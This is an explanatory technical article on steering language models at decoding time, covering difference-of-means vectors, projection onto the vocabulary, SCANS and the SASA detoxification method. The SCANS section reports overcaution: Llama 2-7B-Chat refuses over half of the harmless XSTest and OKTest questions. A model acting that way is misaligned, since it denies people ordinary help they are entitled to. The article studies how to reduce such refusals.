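# Steering language models at decoding time with vectors from their hidden states, and how it interacts with prompting

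## How a model chooses its next token, and where it can be steered

A large language model is a program that continues text. It gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) a probability, picks one token, adds it to the end and repeats. Developers train their models to avoid harmful continuations, but training is expensive and doesn't prevent all of them, so researchers also look for ways to change a finished model's behaviour while it runs, which is commonly called steering. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) sorts steering methods by the part of the model they act on: the input, the weights, the hidden states or the output. Changing the weights usually involves retraining. The other methods leave the weights unchanged and shift the probabilities of the next token.

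### One generation step

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes how a model produces a token in five stages. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the model's vocabulary. An embedding matrix turns each number into a vector. A stack of layers transforms these vectors, and a prediction head converts the last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling rule then picks a token.

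Most of the work happens in the layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is the hidden state, the model's representation of the text up to that position. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the update that layer $\ell$ makes at position $i$ as

$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

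The attention term brings in information only from position $i$ and earlier positions. The MLP term comes from a small neural network that processes each position separately. Each layer adds these terms to the existing vector, so a hidden state is a running sum, and a researcher can add another vector to it just as the layers do.

After the last layer, most current models rescale the hidden state to a standard size (the final normalisation) and multiply it by the output matrix $W_U$:

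$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(L)}).$$

Each row of $W_U$ belongs to one vocabulary token. A token's score, its logit, is the dot product of its row with the rescaled hidden state, and it grows as the two line up more closely. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Other methods sample at random from the distribution, often after dividing all logits by a number called the temperature and removing the least probable tokens. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens.

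### What adding a number to a logit does

The odds of a token $v$ with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. By the softmax formula, this equals $e^{z_v}$ divided by the sum of $e^{z_u}$ over all other tokens $u$. Adding $d$ to $z_v$ alone therefore multiplies the token's odds by $e^d$, which raises its log-odds by $d$. Adding the same $d$ to every logit changes nothing because the factor $e^d$ cancels, so only differences between the adjustments affect the probabilities.

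A fixed multiplication of the odds has very different effects on the probability, depending on where the token started:

| Probability before | After $d = +2$ | After $d = -2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 0.14% |
| 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability by 38 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but by less than 2 points if it starts at 98%. If a model already gives 98% to the word that opens a refusal, a further push towards refusal barely changes that word's probability, and an equal push away from refusal still leaves it at 87%. Under greedy decoding, an adjustment changes the output only if it changes which token ranks first.

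For a sense of scale, OpenAI's API reference describes a setting that adds a bias between −100 and 100 to chosen tokens before sampling. Values between −1 and 1 make a token somewhat more or less likely, and values near the ends of the range ban it or force it. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, add a constant to the logits of tokens that are typical of a target style, with word counts from labelled texts as their only guide. They restrict the addition to tokens that the model already ranks among its top candidates, to keep the text plausible. When they steered the reading level of Llama 3.1 8B, a base model without instruction training, accuracy peaked at a constant of 1.5, which multiplies the odds of the favoured group by about 4.5. (A temperature below 1 makes the effective factor larger, because the division by temperature stretches the adjustment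 along with everything else.)

### Finding a direction for safety

Word counts ignore context, and a word like "kill" is harmless in a question about a frozen computer program. Hidden states do take the context in, which is the reason for looking there. The usual recipe is short. Collect examples of safe and unsafe text, run the model on all of them, record the hidden state at one chosen layer for each, and subtract one average from the other:

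$$v = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{h \in S} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{h \in U} h,$$

where $S$ and $U$ are the sets of hidden states from safe and unsafe examples. The result is a steering vector, and it points from the average unsafe state to the average safe one. Activation steering adds it back while the model runs, $h' = h + \lambda v$, with $\lambda$ setting the strength. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, and *SafeSteer* (2025) both build a separate vector of this kind for each category of harm.

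The subtraction picks up every systematic difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. If the unsafe examples are also shorter or ruder, length and rudeness end up in the vector. Matched pairs reduce this problem. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, extract vectors for formatting rules from pairs of prompts that are identical except for one appended instruction, such as "Answer in lowercase". Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, note that averaging the differences within pairs gives exactly the same vector as subtracting the averages. Another method is to train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of hidden states apart and use its weights as the vector. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) compares this with the difference of means, using only 50 positive and 50 negative examples. The classifier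 also gives every hidden state a margin, which is its signed distance from the boundary between safe and unsafe.

All of this assumes that the behaviour is close to a single direction, which is true of only some behaviours. Braun tested difference-of-means vectors with Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable where the differences from individual pairs pointed the same way, and where the two groups were further apart along the vector. Researchers can check both before steering.

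Even a good vector has no fixed effect on the logits. It passes through all the remaining layers first, and *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) makes the point that its effect on the output depends both on the hidden state it meets and on the computation that follows. Cai and colleagues put a bound on this. For a small strength $\lambda$, the change in the logits is

$$\Delta z = \lambda J v + r, \qquad |r_i| \le \tfrac{1}{2} M_i \lambda^2 \lVert v \rVert^2,$$

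where $J$ is the matrix of slopes of the logits with respect to the hidden state and $M_i$ limits how sharply logit $i$ can curve nearby. Doubling the strength doubles the predictable part and quadruples the bound on the unpredictable part. This is one reason why researchers have to try out a range of strengths instead of calculating the right one.

### Three places to intervene

Prompting requires the least access. Anyone who can send text to a model can put a safety instruction before a request, but the instruction affects the logits only through the model's own computation. Editing hidden states requires running the model oneself, or at least having full access to its internals. *SafeSteer* states this white-box requirement, which explains why nearly all the experiments in this field use models with published weights.

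Logit adjustments fall in between, and the access they need depends on where the adjustment comes from. A fixed bias on a few tokens can work through an ordinary commercial interface if the provider offers the setting. The method of An and colleagues needs the full list of logits at every step, but nothing from inside the layers. An adjustment calculated from a safety vector depends on the hidden states, so it needs the same access as activation steering even though it changes only the logits.

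The three also differ in how they affect later tokens. When a model processes a token, each layer computes a key and a value from the hidden state at that position and stores them in the key-value cache. The key determines how much later positions attend to this one, and the value is the information they get from it. A safety prompt's keys and values stay in the cache, so later tokens can attend to it throughout the response. An edit to a hidden state at layer $\ell$ changes the states in the layers above it, and therefore the keys and values stored there. Belitsky and colleagues describe the effect as spreading upwards through the layers and forwards into later tokens, and warn that repeating the edit at every step can compound it until the text degrades. The settings in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) give an idea of how much placement matters.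 The largest strength was 3 when the vector was applied to every token, compared with 50 for Gemma and 80 for LLaMA when it was applied only to the last prompt token.

A logit edit doesn't change the cached keys and values, which are exactly what the unmodified model would have computed for the same text. It affects later tokens only through the token that the sampling rule picks. For example, an adjustment that changes an opening "Sure" to "Sorry" affects the rest of the answer only because the model now continues from "Sorry". If the opening word stays the same, the adjustment has no effect. The same is true of an edit to the hidden state after the last layer. No later layer computes keys or values from that state, so the edit is equivalent to a logit adjustment, which can be calculated using the output matrix.

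In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) measured how much the trace in the cache matters, though with vectors for positive and negative emotional tone, not safety. They steered a model while it wrote passages about one of two meaningless "zones", switched the steering off, and asked the model to choose a zone. Then they fed the same text through the model again without steering and compared the two choices. The text alone shifted the choice in the direction of the steering, and the original cache shifted it further. The extra shift also appeared when the model wrote every passage unsteered and the vector was present only while the cache was being built. Five of seven open-weight models showed this extra shift clearly.

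Zhu and Zhu prove that, under a mild condition on the attention weights, changing the hidden state of one existing token can give an attention head exactly the same output as adding one token to the prompt. The proof covers a single layer with the rest of the context held fixed, and they do not claim that whole prompts and vectors are interchangeable. Their experiments on four models and five tasks are consistent with this result. Steering for a short span starting at the last prompt token, sometimes for that token only, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

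### Measures

Experiments on toxicity mostly use *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of sentence openings for a model to complete. An automatic classifier scores the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among 25 completions of a prompt, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 completions scores 0.5 or more. Both measures rise with the number of completions, so results from 25 completions are not comparable with those from *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), which uses 10. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* also reports average toxicity, which does not rise with the number of completions.

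Attack success rate is the share of adversarial requests that a model answers harmfully. Some papers instead report its complement, the defence success rate. Wang and colleagues report a rate of 72.4% on harmful requests for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without steering, which means it answered 27.6% of them harmfully. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and is often tested with the safe half of XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so neither measure means much without the other.

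Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and a sharp rise usually means the text has become less fluent. In An and colleagues' politeness experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, logit steering reached 77.2% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for a prompt, while perplexity rose from 18.6 to 25.9.

KL divergence compares the next-token distribution $P'$ under an intervention with the reference distribution $P$, the one the model produces when left alone:

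$$D(P' \,\|\, P) = \sum_v P'(v) \log \frac{P'(v)}{P(v)}.$$

This measure is zero when nothing has changed. For the adjustment of +2 in the table above, it is 0.33 for the token that started at 50% and 0.012 for the one that started at 98%. Because it depends only on output probabilities, it can compare the effects of a prompt and a vector on the same scale, although one acts on text and the other on hidden states. It measures how large a change is, but not whether the change is an improvement.

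Steering with a safety vector raises three questions. The first is how to turn a direction among hidden states into a number for each candidate token, which published methods do in quite different ways. The second is what the adjustment adds when the model's answers are already mostly safe, since it can barely change the probability of a near-certain token. The third is how the vector compares with a safety prompt, which is much easier to use, and what happens when the two are used together.

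## Projecting a vector onto the vocabulary

The output matrix turns a hidden state into logits, and it can do the same to a steering vector. Multiplying the two gives one number per vocabulary token, which is the simplest way to get from a direction in hidden-state space to a set of logit adjustments. Let $h$ be the final hidden state after normalisation, so that $z = W_U h$. Adding $\lambda v$ to it gives

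$$W_U(h + \lambda v) = W_U h + \lambda W_U v.$$

The first term is the original logits and the second is the adjustment. Each token's logit changes by $\lambda$ times the dot product of its row of $W_U$ with $v$. Since $h$ does not appear in the second term, the adjustment is the same for every text. A researcher could calculate $W_U v$ once, store it as a table with one entry per token, and add $\lambda$ times those entries to the logits at every step without editing the hidden state.

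### A four-token example

As an example, a model could have a vocabulary of four tokens and two-dimensional hidden states, with $h = (1, 0)$, $v = (0, 1)$ and $\lambda = 1$.

| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Logit before | Adjustment | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.475 | 0.242 |
| Sorry | (1, 2) | 1 | +2 | 3 | 0.175 | 0.657 |
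| The | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.175 | 0.089 |
| hate | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0.175 | 0.012 |

The logit of "Sure" stays at 2, but its probability halves because "Sorry" now takes a much larger share of the probability. "Sure" remains 2.7 times as likely as "The", since neither logit moved. Under greedy decoding, the output switches from "Sure" to "Sorry" once $\lambda$ passes 0.5, where both logits equal 2.

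As with any logit adjustment, the effect depends on the starting probabilities. If another request gives $h = (3, 0)$, the same vector only lowers the probability of "Sure" from 87% to 70%, and the greedy choice would change only with a $\lambda$ above 1.5.

A constant adjustment is also as blind to context as a word count. The hidden states that went into the vector did reflect context, but the multiplication by $W_U$ leaves only a fixed preference for some tokens over others. (SASA, the method in the next section, gets around this by calculating a new margin for each candidate token in its context.)

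### Vectors added at earlier layers

The identity is exact only for a vector that enters after the final normalisation. Most experiments add their vectors well before that.

Even one step earlier, just before the normalisation, the adjustment starts to depend on the text. Most current models use root-mean-square normalisation, which divides the hidden state by the typical size of its entries, $\sigma$, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain, $\gamma$. Gupta (2026), in *Liar, Liar*, a self-published and unreviewed manuscript, works out the matrix of slopes for this operation:

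$$N(h) = \frac{1}{\sigma(h)}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\left(I - \frac{hh^\top}{d\,\sigma(h)^2}\right), \qquad \sigma(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\lVert h\rVert^2 + \varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in $h$ and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The bracket removes almost all of the part of $v$ that points along $h$, because normalisation cancels a change in length. The factor $1/\sigma$ means that if the hidden state is twice as long, the same vector moves the logits half as far.

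A vector added at an earlier layer also passes through the remaining layers. Let $J(h)$ be the Jacobian of everything between the point where the vector enters and the output matrix, which means the matrix of slopes of the normalised final state with respect to $h$. For a small $\lambda$,

$$\Delta z \approx \lambda\, W_U J(h)\, v.$$

The product $W_U J(h)$ is the matrix of logit slopes in the bound from Cai and colleagues, and it depends on $h$. In the toy vocabulary, for example, a later layer might pass on the second number when the question is about poisoning a neighbour but cancel it when the question is about killing a frozen program. The logit of "Sorry" would then rise by 2 for the first question and not change for the second.

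Because every layer adds its output to a running sum, Gupta can split this change into two parts:

$$\Delta z \approx \underbrace{\lambda W_U N v}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda W_U N M v}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

Here $N$ is the normalisation matrix above, evaluated at the final hidden state, and $M$ collects the responses of all later attention and MLP blocks. On the direct path, the vector stays in the running sum and reaches the output matrix unchanged. On the indirect path, the vector changes the input to later blocks, so they add something different to the sum. The derivation holds earlier positions fixed, so it leaves out any effect the vector has through the key-value cache.

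Researchers often interpret a mid-layer vector by multiplying it by $W_U$ and looking at the highest-scoring tokens, a method called the logit lens. By this formula, the logit lens shows only the direct part of the vector's effect, often without the correction for normalisation. How much this leaves out has to be measured.

### Last-layer vectors in two models

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, compared vectors at every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Theirs are not safety vectors. They froze each model, placed a vector of zeros at the output of one layer, and used reinforcement learning to adjust it until the model solved more mathematics problems. Training the vector in this way gives a fair idea of the most that a constant addition at that layer can achieve, which a difference of means does not. These are the results for Qwen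 with sampling at temperature 1:

| Intervention | Mean accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 14.3% |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4% |
| Vector at the layer before it | 36.9% |
| Vector at the best single layer (layer 16) | 40.1% |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8% |

Only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after the last-layer vector, so it can do little more than favour some tokens over others. It still closed just over half of the gap between the original model and full fine-tuning. To find out how, Sinii and colleagues multiplied the vector by the output matrix, leaving out the normalisation. It aligned best with the token "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37 (1 would mean the same direction). On 1,000 problems, the vector also raised the probability of "To" more than that of any other token, almost entirely at the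 first token of the response.

To check this, they removed the vector and ended the prompt with "To", so the unmodified model had to continue from that word. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector, so most of the benefit of applying the vector at every step of each solution came from one word at the start.

In Llama the pattern was similar but weaker. No token had a cosine similarity with the vector above 0.12, and the closest tokens were variants of "Step" and "final". Starting the response with "Step" improved accuracy, and under greedy decoding it worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that this is because a last-layer vector cannot take position into account, so it keeps disturbing later tokens after helping with the first. Likewise, a last-layer safety vector that makes "Sorry" more likely at the start of a response would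 also make it more likely in the middle of a harmless recipe.

Vectors from earlier layers worked differently. Sinii and colleagues recorded the average shift each vector caused in Qwen's final hidden state. The shifts from all the earlier layers were similar to one another, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75, but their similarity to the shift from the last-layer vector was only about 0.21. Adding an early vector therefore does not have the same effect on the final hidden state as adding the last-layer vector.

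The source of the difference is easiest to see at the second-to-last layer, because only one block remains after it. When the researchers added Qwen's vector for that layer after the final block instead of before it, accuracy fell to roughly the level of the last-layer vector. When the vector bypassed only the attention part of the block, it kept more than half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama, which suggests that the MLP is the main contributor. When the vector passed through the whole block, it still promoted "To" at the start, but it also favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", along with line breaks and the markers that open a Python comment. Passing through this one block added more than 7 points of accuracy in Qwen, so the indirect term is too large to ignore, at least for these vectors.

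### Choosing layers by their projected words

Projection can also help decide where to steer. Cao, Yang and Zhao, in *SCANS*, used it to address over-refusal in Llama 2 chat models and Vicuna, an open model that refuses less often. At every layer, they calculated a difference of means from 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions, choosing the sign so that each vector points towards refusal. They then divided the layers into three groups, extracted the main direction of each group by principal component analysis, and multiplied it by the output matrix.

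In Llama 2-7B-Chat, the top ten tokens for the middle layers included "rejected", "impossible", "reject" and "cannot". The other six were fragments such as "zas" and "lio". The early and late layers gave only fragments and unrelated words. Cao and colleagues concluded that the middle layers are the ones that matter for refusal, and applied steering at those layers.

The refusal vector can't help with over-refusal if it is always applied in the same direction, so SCANS chooses the direction for each request. It appends "Sure" to the request and measures how the hidden state changes between the end of the request and the end of "Sure". If this change resembles the average change for known harmful requests, SCANS adds the refusal vector. Otherwise, it subtracts it. The table shows the results of steering each group of layers in Llama 2-7B-Chat. OKTest contains harmless questions similar to those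 in XSTest, and AdvBench contains harmful requests.

| Layers steered | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Refused, XSTest (harmless) | Refused, OKTest (harmless) | Refused, AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.76 | 58.0% | 53.7% | 100% |
| Early (0–9) | 2,946 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Middle (10–20) | 9.32 | 9.2% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| Late (21–31) | 8.15 | 12.0% | 7.0% | 98.9% |

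Steering the early layers destroyed the model's fluency. The middle layers did best on refusals, as the projection had suggested, but the late layers were close behind and did less damage to perplexity. In Vicuna 7B, the late layers did slightly better on OKTest (2.3% against 3.0%) but refused fewer harmful requests from AdvBench (93.4% against 99.0%). The projection therefore identified a good group of layers, but the top tokens of the late-layer vector wrongly suggested that it would have no effect on refusals. The method may partly explain this, since a main direction taken across about ten layers can hide refusal words that would show up in a single layer.

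The results also depend heavily on the gate's similarity threshold, which Cao and colleagues set at 0.75 for Llama 2-7B-Chat. At that setting, the model refused 9.2% of the harmless XSTest questions and 93.5% of the harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 raised harmless refusals to 33.2%, while raising it to 0.80 reduced harmful refusals to 71%. Changing the strength of the vector between 1.5 and 4 made far less difference. For comparison, a prompt meant to reduce exaggerated refusals brought the harmless rate down to 36.4%. The method also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, from 47.2% to 40.5% in the 7B model, but only from 53.6% to 53.0% in Llama 2-13B-Chat.

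### Is steering more than favouring certain words?

A vector that makes a model more honest or more cautious may change something like the model's assessment of the situation, which later layers then use, or it may just make words like "honest" and "sorry" more likely. An ordinary steering experiment cannot separate the two, because its result combines the vector's indirect effect through later layers with its direct effect on word probabilities.

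Gupta proposes a test for vectors that reduce deception. The idea is to remove the vector's direct effect on a chosen set $T$ of telling words, such as "lie", "trick", "true" and "honest", and see how much of the steering remains. Removing the direct effect on every word is impossible. Llama 2-7B, for example, has 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and its output matrix has full rank, so any vector other than zero changes some logit. For a small set of words, though, there is plenty of room. Let $A$ contain the rows of $W_U N$ that belong to $T$. The new vector is

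$$v_\perp = v - A^{+}A\,v,$$

where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$. This is the closest vector to $v$ for which $A v_\perp = 0$, so to first order it has no direct effect on the logits of the words in $T$. The test then compares the change in a deception score with the new vector to the change with the original:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{score with } v_\perp - \text{score without steering}}{\text{score with } v - \text{score without steering}}.$$

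A $\rho$ near 0 means the steering worked mainly by favouring the chosen words, while a $\rho$ near 1 means most of the effect came from something else. Gupta expects values in between and suggests testing Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models. The manuscript reports no experiments, so $\rho$ has not yet been measured for any model.

The test has a weakness, as the four-token example shows. If $T$ contains only "Sorry" and we ignore normalisation, the projection changes $v$ from $(0, 1)$ to $(-0.4, 0.2)$ and the logit of "Sorry" stays at 1. But the new vector lowers the logits of "Sure" and "hate" by 0.8 and that of "The" by 0.4, so the probability of "Sorry" rises from 17.5% to 30%. In a hidden state with thousands of entries, removing a few directions would have much smaller side effects. The vector could still change the probabilities of words in $T$, because it keeps its direct effect on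 all words outside $T$, including unlisted synonyms. Gupta acknowledges the effect on unlisted words and plans to measure it. A second version of the test compares the average log-probability of the honest words with that of the deceptive words. The indirect changes in probability don't affect this comparison, because a change in the other logits shifts both averages equally.

A longer list creates the opposite problem, because each added word removes another direction from $v$, whether or not that direction had anything to do with the word's meaning. In the toy example, "Sorry" and "hate" together span the whole space, so removing both leaves nothing of the vector. If $\rho$ shrinks as the list grows, Gupta takes this as a sign that steering works through vocabulary, but some shrinkage would happen anyway. A control that removes the same number of unrelated words would show how much.

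Gupta also suggests paraphrasing the prompts or translating them into another language, a test that is easier to interpret. A vector that only favours certain English words should then lose its effect. Some evidence suggests that vectors can do more than this. As Gupta describes it, a 2026 preprint by Nadaf found that function vectors, which carry a task learned from examples in the prompt, could steer a model even where the logit lens failed to show the steered answer at any intermediate layer. Sinii and colleagues found that, for their mathematics vectors, the last block also contributed a good deal beyond the direct effect. Neither finding concerns honesty or safety vectors, so it is still an open question whether safety vectors do more than favour certain words.

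### Logit adjustments from word statistics

If favouring certain words were enough, there would be no need for hidden states at all. SWAI, the word-count method of An and colleagues, is a good test of how far that gets. It starts from texts with labels, such as polite, neutral and impolite requests. For each token $t$ it compares the log-odds of the token in the target texts with its log-odds in all the others:

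$$s(t) = \log\frac{p_r(t)}{1 - p_r(t)} - \log\frac{p_o(t)}{1 - p_o(t)},$$

where $p_r$ and $p_o$ are the token's share of the target texts and of the other texts, with a small amount added to each count so that no share is zero. A rare word can get an extreme score by chance, so the method divides $s(t)$ by an estimate of its standard error, $\sqrt{1/c_r(t) + 1/c_o(t)}$, where $c_r$ and $c_o$ are the token's two adjusted counts. At each step it then takes the model's 100 most likely tokens, finds the 50 with the highest scores, and adds 1.5 to their logits.

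The projected vector $W_U v$ adjusts the score of every token in the vocabulary, even unsuitable ones. The limit to 100 candidates fixes this problem.

An and colleagues compared SWAI with a prompt and with two older methods, GeDi and DExperts, which get their adjustments from extra language models trained on labelled text. They did not include activation steering. GPT-4o judged whether each text had the intended property. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B:

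| Method | Reading level | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 37.1% | 56.7% |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 22.1% |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 68.8% |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 77.2% |

Both tasks have three classes, so the prompt barely beat guessing on reading level. This is weak evidence about prompts in general, since the model was a base model. The result for SWAI is more convincing because controls showed that accuracy depended on the word scores. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among tokens, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points, depending on the class. When they asked for elementary texts but used the scores for advanced ones, accuracy on the elementary class fell from 91.7% to 9.5%.

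The method suits reading level and politeness, which depend heavily on word choice, but safety is harder. The toxicity test required methods to produce toxic text when that was the target, so it measured general control rather than protection. SWAI succeeded in 38.5% of those cases, compared with 0.5% for the prompt and 58.3% for DExperts. However, SWAI was more precise than DExperts. Of its texts judged toxic, 97.6% were meant to be toxic, compared with 72.2% for DExperts.

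A table like this would make a poor safety filter. The 50 tokens most typical of toxic text include many insults, but also "her", "she", "woman", "women" and "black". The non-toxic list includes "government", "million", "company" and "officials". Steering towards the non-toxic list would make a model sound more like a business report and make it less likely to mention women, but would still let through calmly worded instructions for making a poison.

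Hu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation*, also work without a hidden-state direction, but their adjustments do depend on context. They fine-tune a model for one pass through the data of a task, or part of it, and then compare its next-token probabilities $P_\phi$ with those of the original model, $P_\theta$, at every step. Their "steering vector" is a list of logit adjustments derived from the gradient of the KL divergence between the two. With the sign that matches their stated aim of pushing further in the direction of the fine-tuning, the adjustment simplifies to

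$$\delta(t) = P_\phi(t)\left(\log\frac{P_\phi(t)}{P_\theta(t)} - D(P_\phi \,\|\, P_\theta)\right).$$

A token's score rises if fine-tuning raised its log-probability by more than the average, and falls otherwise. The printed formula has the opposite sign, which with a positive strength would pull the model back towards its original behaviour. The factor $P_\phi(t)$ keeps the scores of unlikely tokens almost unchanged, and a further rule excludes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. A projected safety vector has neither limit, so it raises the score of "Sorry" by the same amount whether the token's probability is 1% or 50%.

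Hu and colleagues tested the method on ordinary tasks, not on safety. When added to four common fine-tuning techniques, it improved multiple-choice accuracy by up to 5 points and the truthfulness of open-ended answers by 2 points. The method needs the probabilities of both models at each step, and it requires fine-tuning first, which a steering vector is supposed to avoid.

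## SASA: adding a safety margin to the logits

A projected vector gives each token the same adjustment in every context. In *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead calculate a new adjustment for every candidate token at every step. Their method, self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA), appends each candidate to the text, runs the model on the result, and measures how far the new hidden state lies from a boundary between toxic and non-toxic text. SASA raises a candidate's logit more the further its hidden state lies on the non-toxic side.

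### Fitting the boundary

The boundary comes from labelled examples, which can be prompts with responses or single sentences. The model that will later generate the text reads each example, and SASA records the last hidden state at the final token, the one that the output matrix would turn into logits. It treats the toxic and non-toxic states as two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds with different centres but the same shape. Let $\mu_1$ be the mean of the non-toxic states, $\mu_2$ the mean of the toxic ones, and $\Sigma$ their shared covariance matrix, which records how much the states vary within each group. Then

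$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{\mu_1 + \mu_2}{2}.$$

A hidden state $h$ counts as non-toxic if $w^\top(h - b)$ is positive. Suppose the hidden states of toxic and non-toxic text are each Gaussian with the same covariance, and the two classes are equally common. Then no other rule makes fewer mistakes on average, and $w^\top(h - b)$ is half the log-odds that the text is non-toxic.

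The difference $\mu_1 - \mu_2$ is a difference-of-means steering vector. Multiplying it by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which hidden states vary a lot. For example, suppose the means differ by 2 in each of two uncorrelated directions, with a variance of 4 in one and 1 in the other. Then $w = (0.25, 1)$, so the noisier direction gets a quarter of the weight. The same method works with pairs of better and worse responses to the same prompt, with the mean and covariance computed from the differences within pairs.

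Ko and colleagues used about two million online comments from the Jigsaw Unintended Bias dataset, which annotators had rated for toxicity from 0 to 1. They counted a comment as non-toxic only if its score was exactly 0, which gave 1,401,758 non-toxic and 597,754 toxic comments. A mildly rude comment with a score of 0.1 therefore gets the same label as a violent threat. The classifier's accuracy levelled off at around 500,000 comments. IBM's *SASA*, a demonstration notebook for the smallest GPT-2 model, uses only 100, which is too few for the formula as written. The hidden states have 768 entries, so a covariance matrix estimated from 100 examples has no inverse.

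### From margins to logit adjustments

Let $c$ be the text so far and $h(c,t)$ the hidden state after appending candidate token $t$. The candidate's margin is

$$m(t) = \frac{w^\top\big(h(c,t) - b\big)}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

SASA puts the margins of all candidates through a softmax, multiplies the result by a strength $B$, and adds it to the logits:

$$q(t) = \frac{e^{m(t)}}{\sum_u e^{m(u)}}, \qquad P'(t) = \frac{e^{z_t + B q(t)}}{\sum_u e^{z_u + B q(u)}}.$$

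The scaled margins $q(t)$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Setting $B = 0$ gives ordinary sampling, and users can change $B$ without refitting the boundary.

In this invented example, a model can continue "I wish you" with only three possible words, and $B = 5$.

| Candidate | Probability before | Margin | Scaled margin | Adjustment | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| well | 50% | 1 | 0.60 | +3.02 | 83% |
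| were | 30% | 0.5 | 0.37 | +1.83 | 15% |
| die | 20% | −2 | 0.03 | +0.15 | 2% |

The probability of "die" falls from 20% to 2%, as intended. But the probability of "were" also halves, even though "were" is on the non-toxic side of the boundary, because "well" is further into that side. As with logits, only the differences between margins affect the output, so $b$ cancels out and the position of the boundary doesn't matter. SASA therefore keeps steering however safe the text already is, as long as the candidates' margins differ.

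Ko and colleagues give a real example with an abusive message that also ends in "I wish you". Under ordinary sampling, "die" was one of 21 candidates and had a probability of 0.03. It had the lowest margin, and SASA reduced its probability to 0.003. Its odds fell by a factor of about 10, so its logit fell by about 2.3 relative to the other candidates as a group.

In another, less reassuring example from the paper, the candidates were "and", "which", "even", "as" and "so", with "and" at 58% and "even" at 4%. After the adjustment, "even" had 99%, "which" had 1%, and "and" had almost 0%. None of these words is toxic, but SASA raised the probability of "even" because the hidden state after it had a higher margin.

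### Why the formula has this form

SASA's sampling rule is the solution to an optimisation problem. Ko and colleagues look for the distribution $P'$ that maximises

$$\sum_t P'(t)\,q(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{B}\,D(P' \,\|\, P).$$

The first term is the scaled margin that the next token will have on average. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference distribution $P$, and it shrinks as $B$ grows. Their proof adds a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1 and sets the derivatives to zero. There is also a shorter way to see the result. Define

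$$P^*(t) = \frac{P(t)\,e^{Bq(t)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_u P(u)\,e^{Bq(u)}.$$

Solving this for $P(t)$ and substituting it into the KL divergence turns the whole objective into

$$\frac{1}{B}\Big(\log Z - D(P' \,\|\, P^*)\Big).$$

The first part does not depend on $P'$, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $P' = P^*$. Since $P(t)$ is proportional to $e^{z_t}$, $P^*$ is the softmax of $z_t + Bq(t)$.

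Developers often use the same trade-off between a reward and a KL penalty when they train models by reinforcement learning. SASA applies it at each generation step without changing the model's weights.

The proof shows that SASA makes the best tradeoff between its score and the KL penalty, but it would work for any scores in place of $q$, even useless ones, so it doesn't show that $q$ measures toxicity well. It also covers only one token at a time, so the best choice for the current token can still lead to a sentence that is hard to finish without toxic language.

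### How strong the adjustment can get

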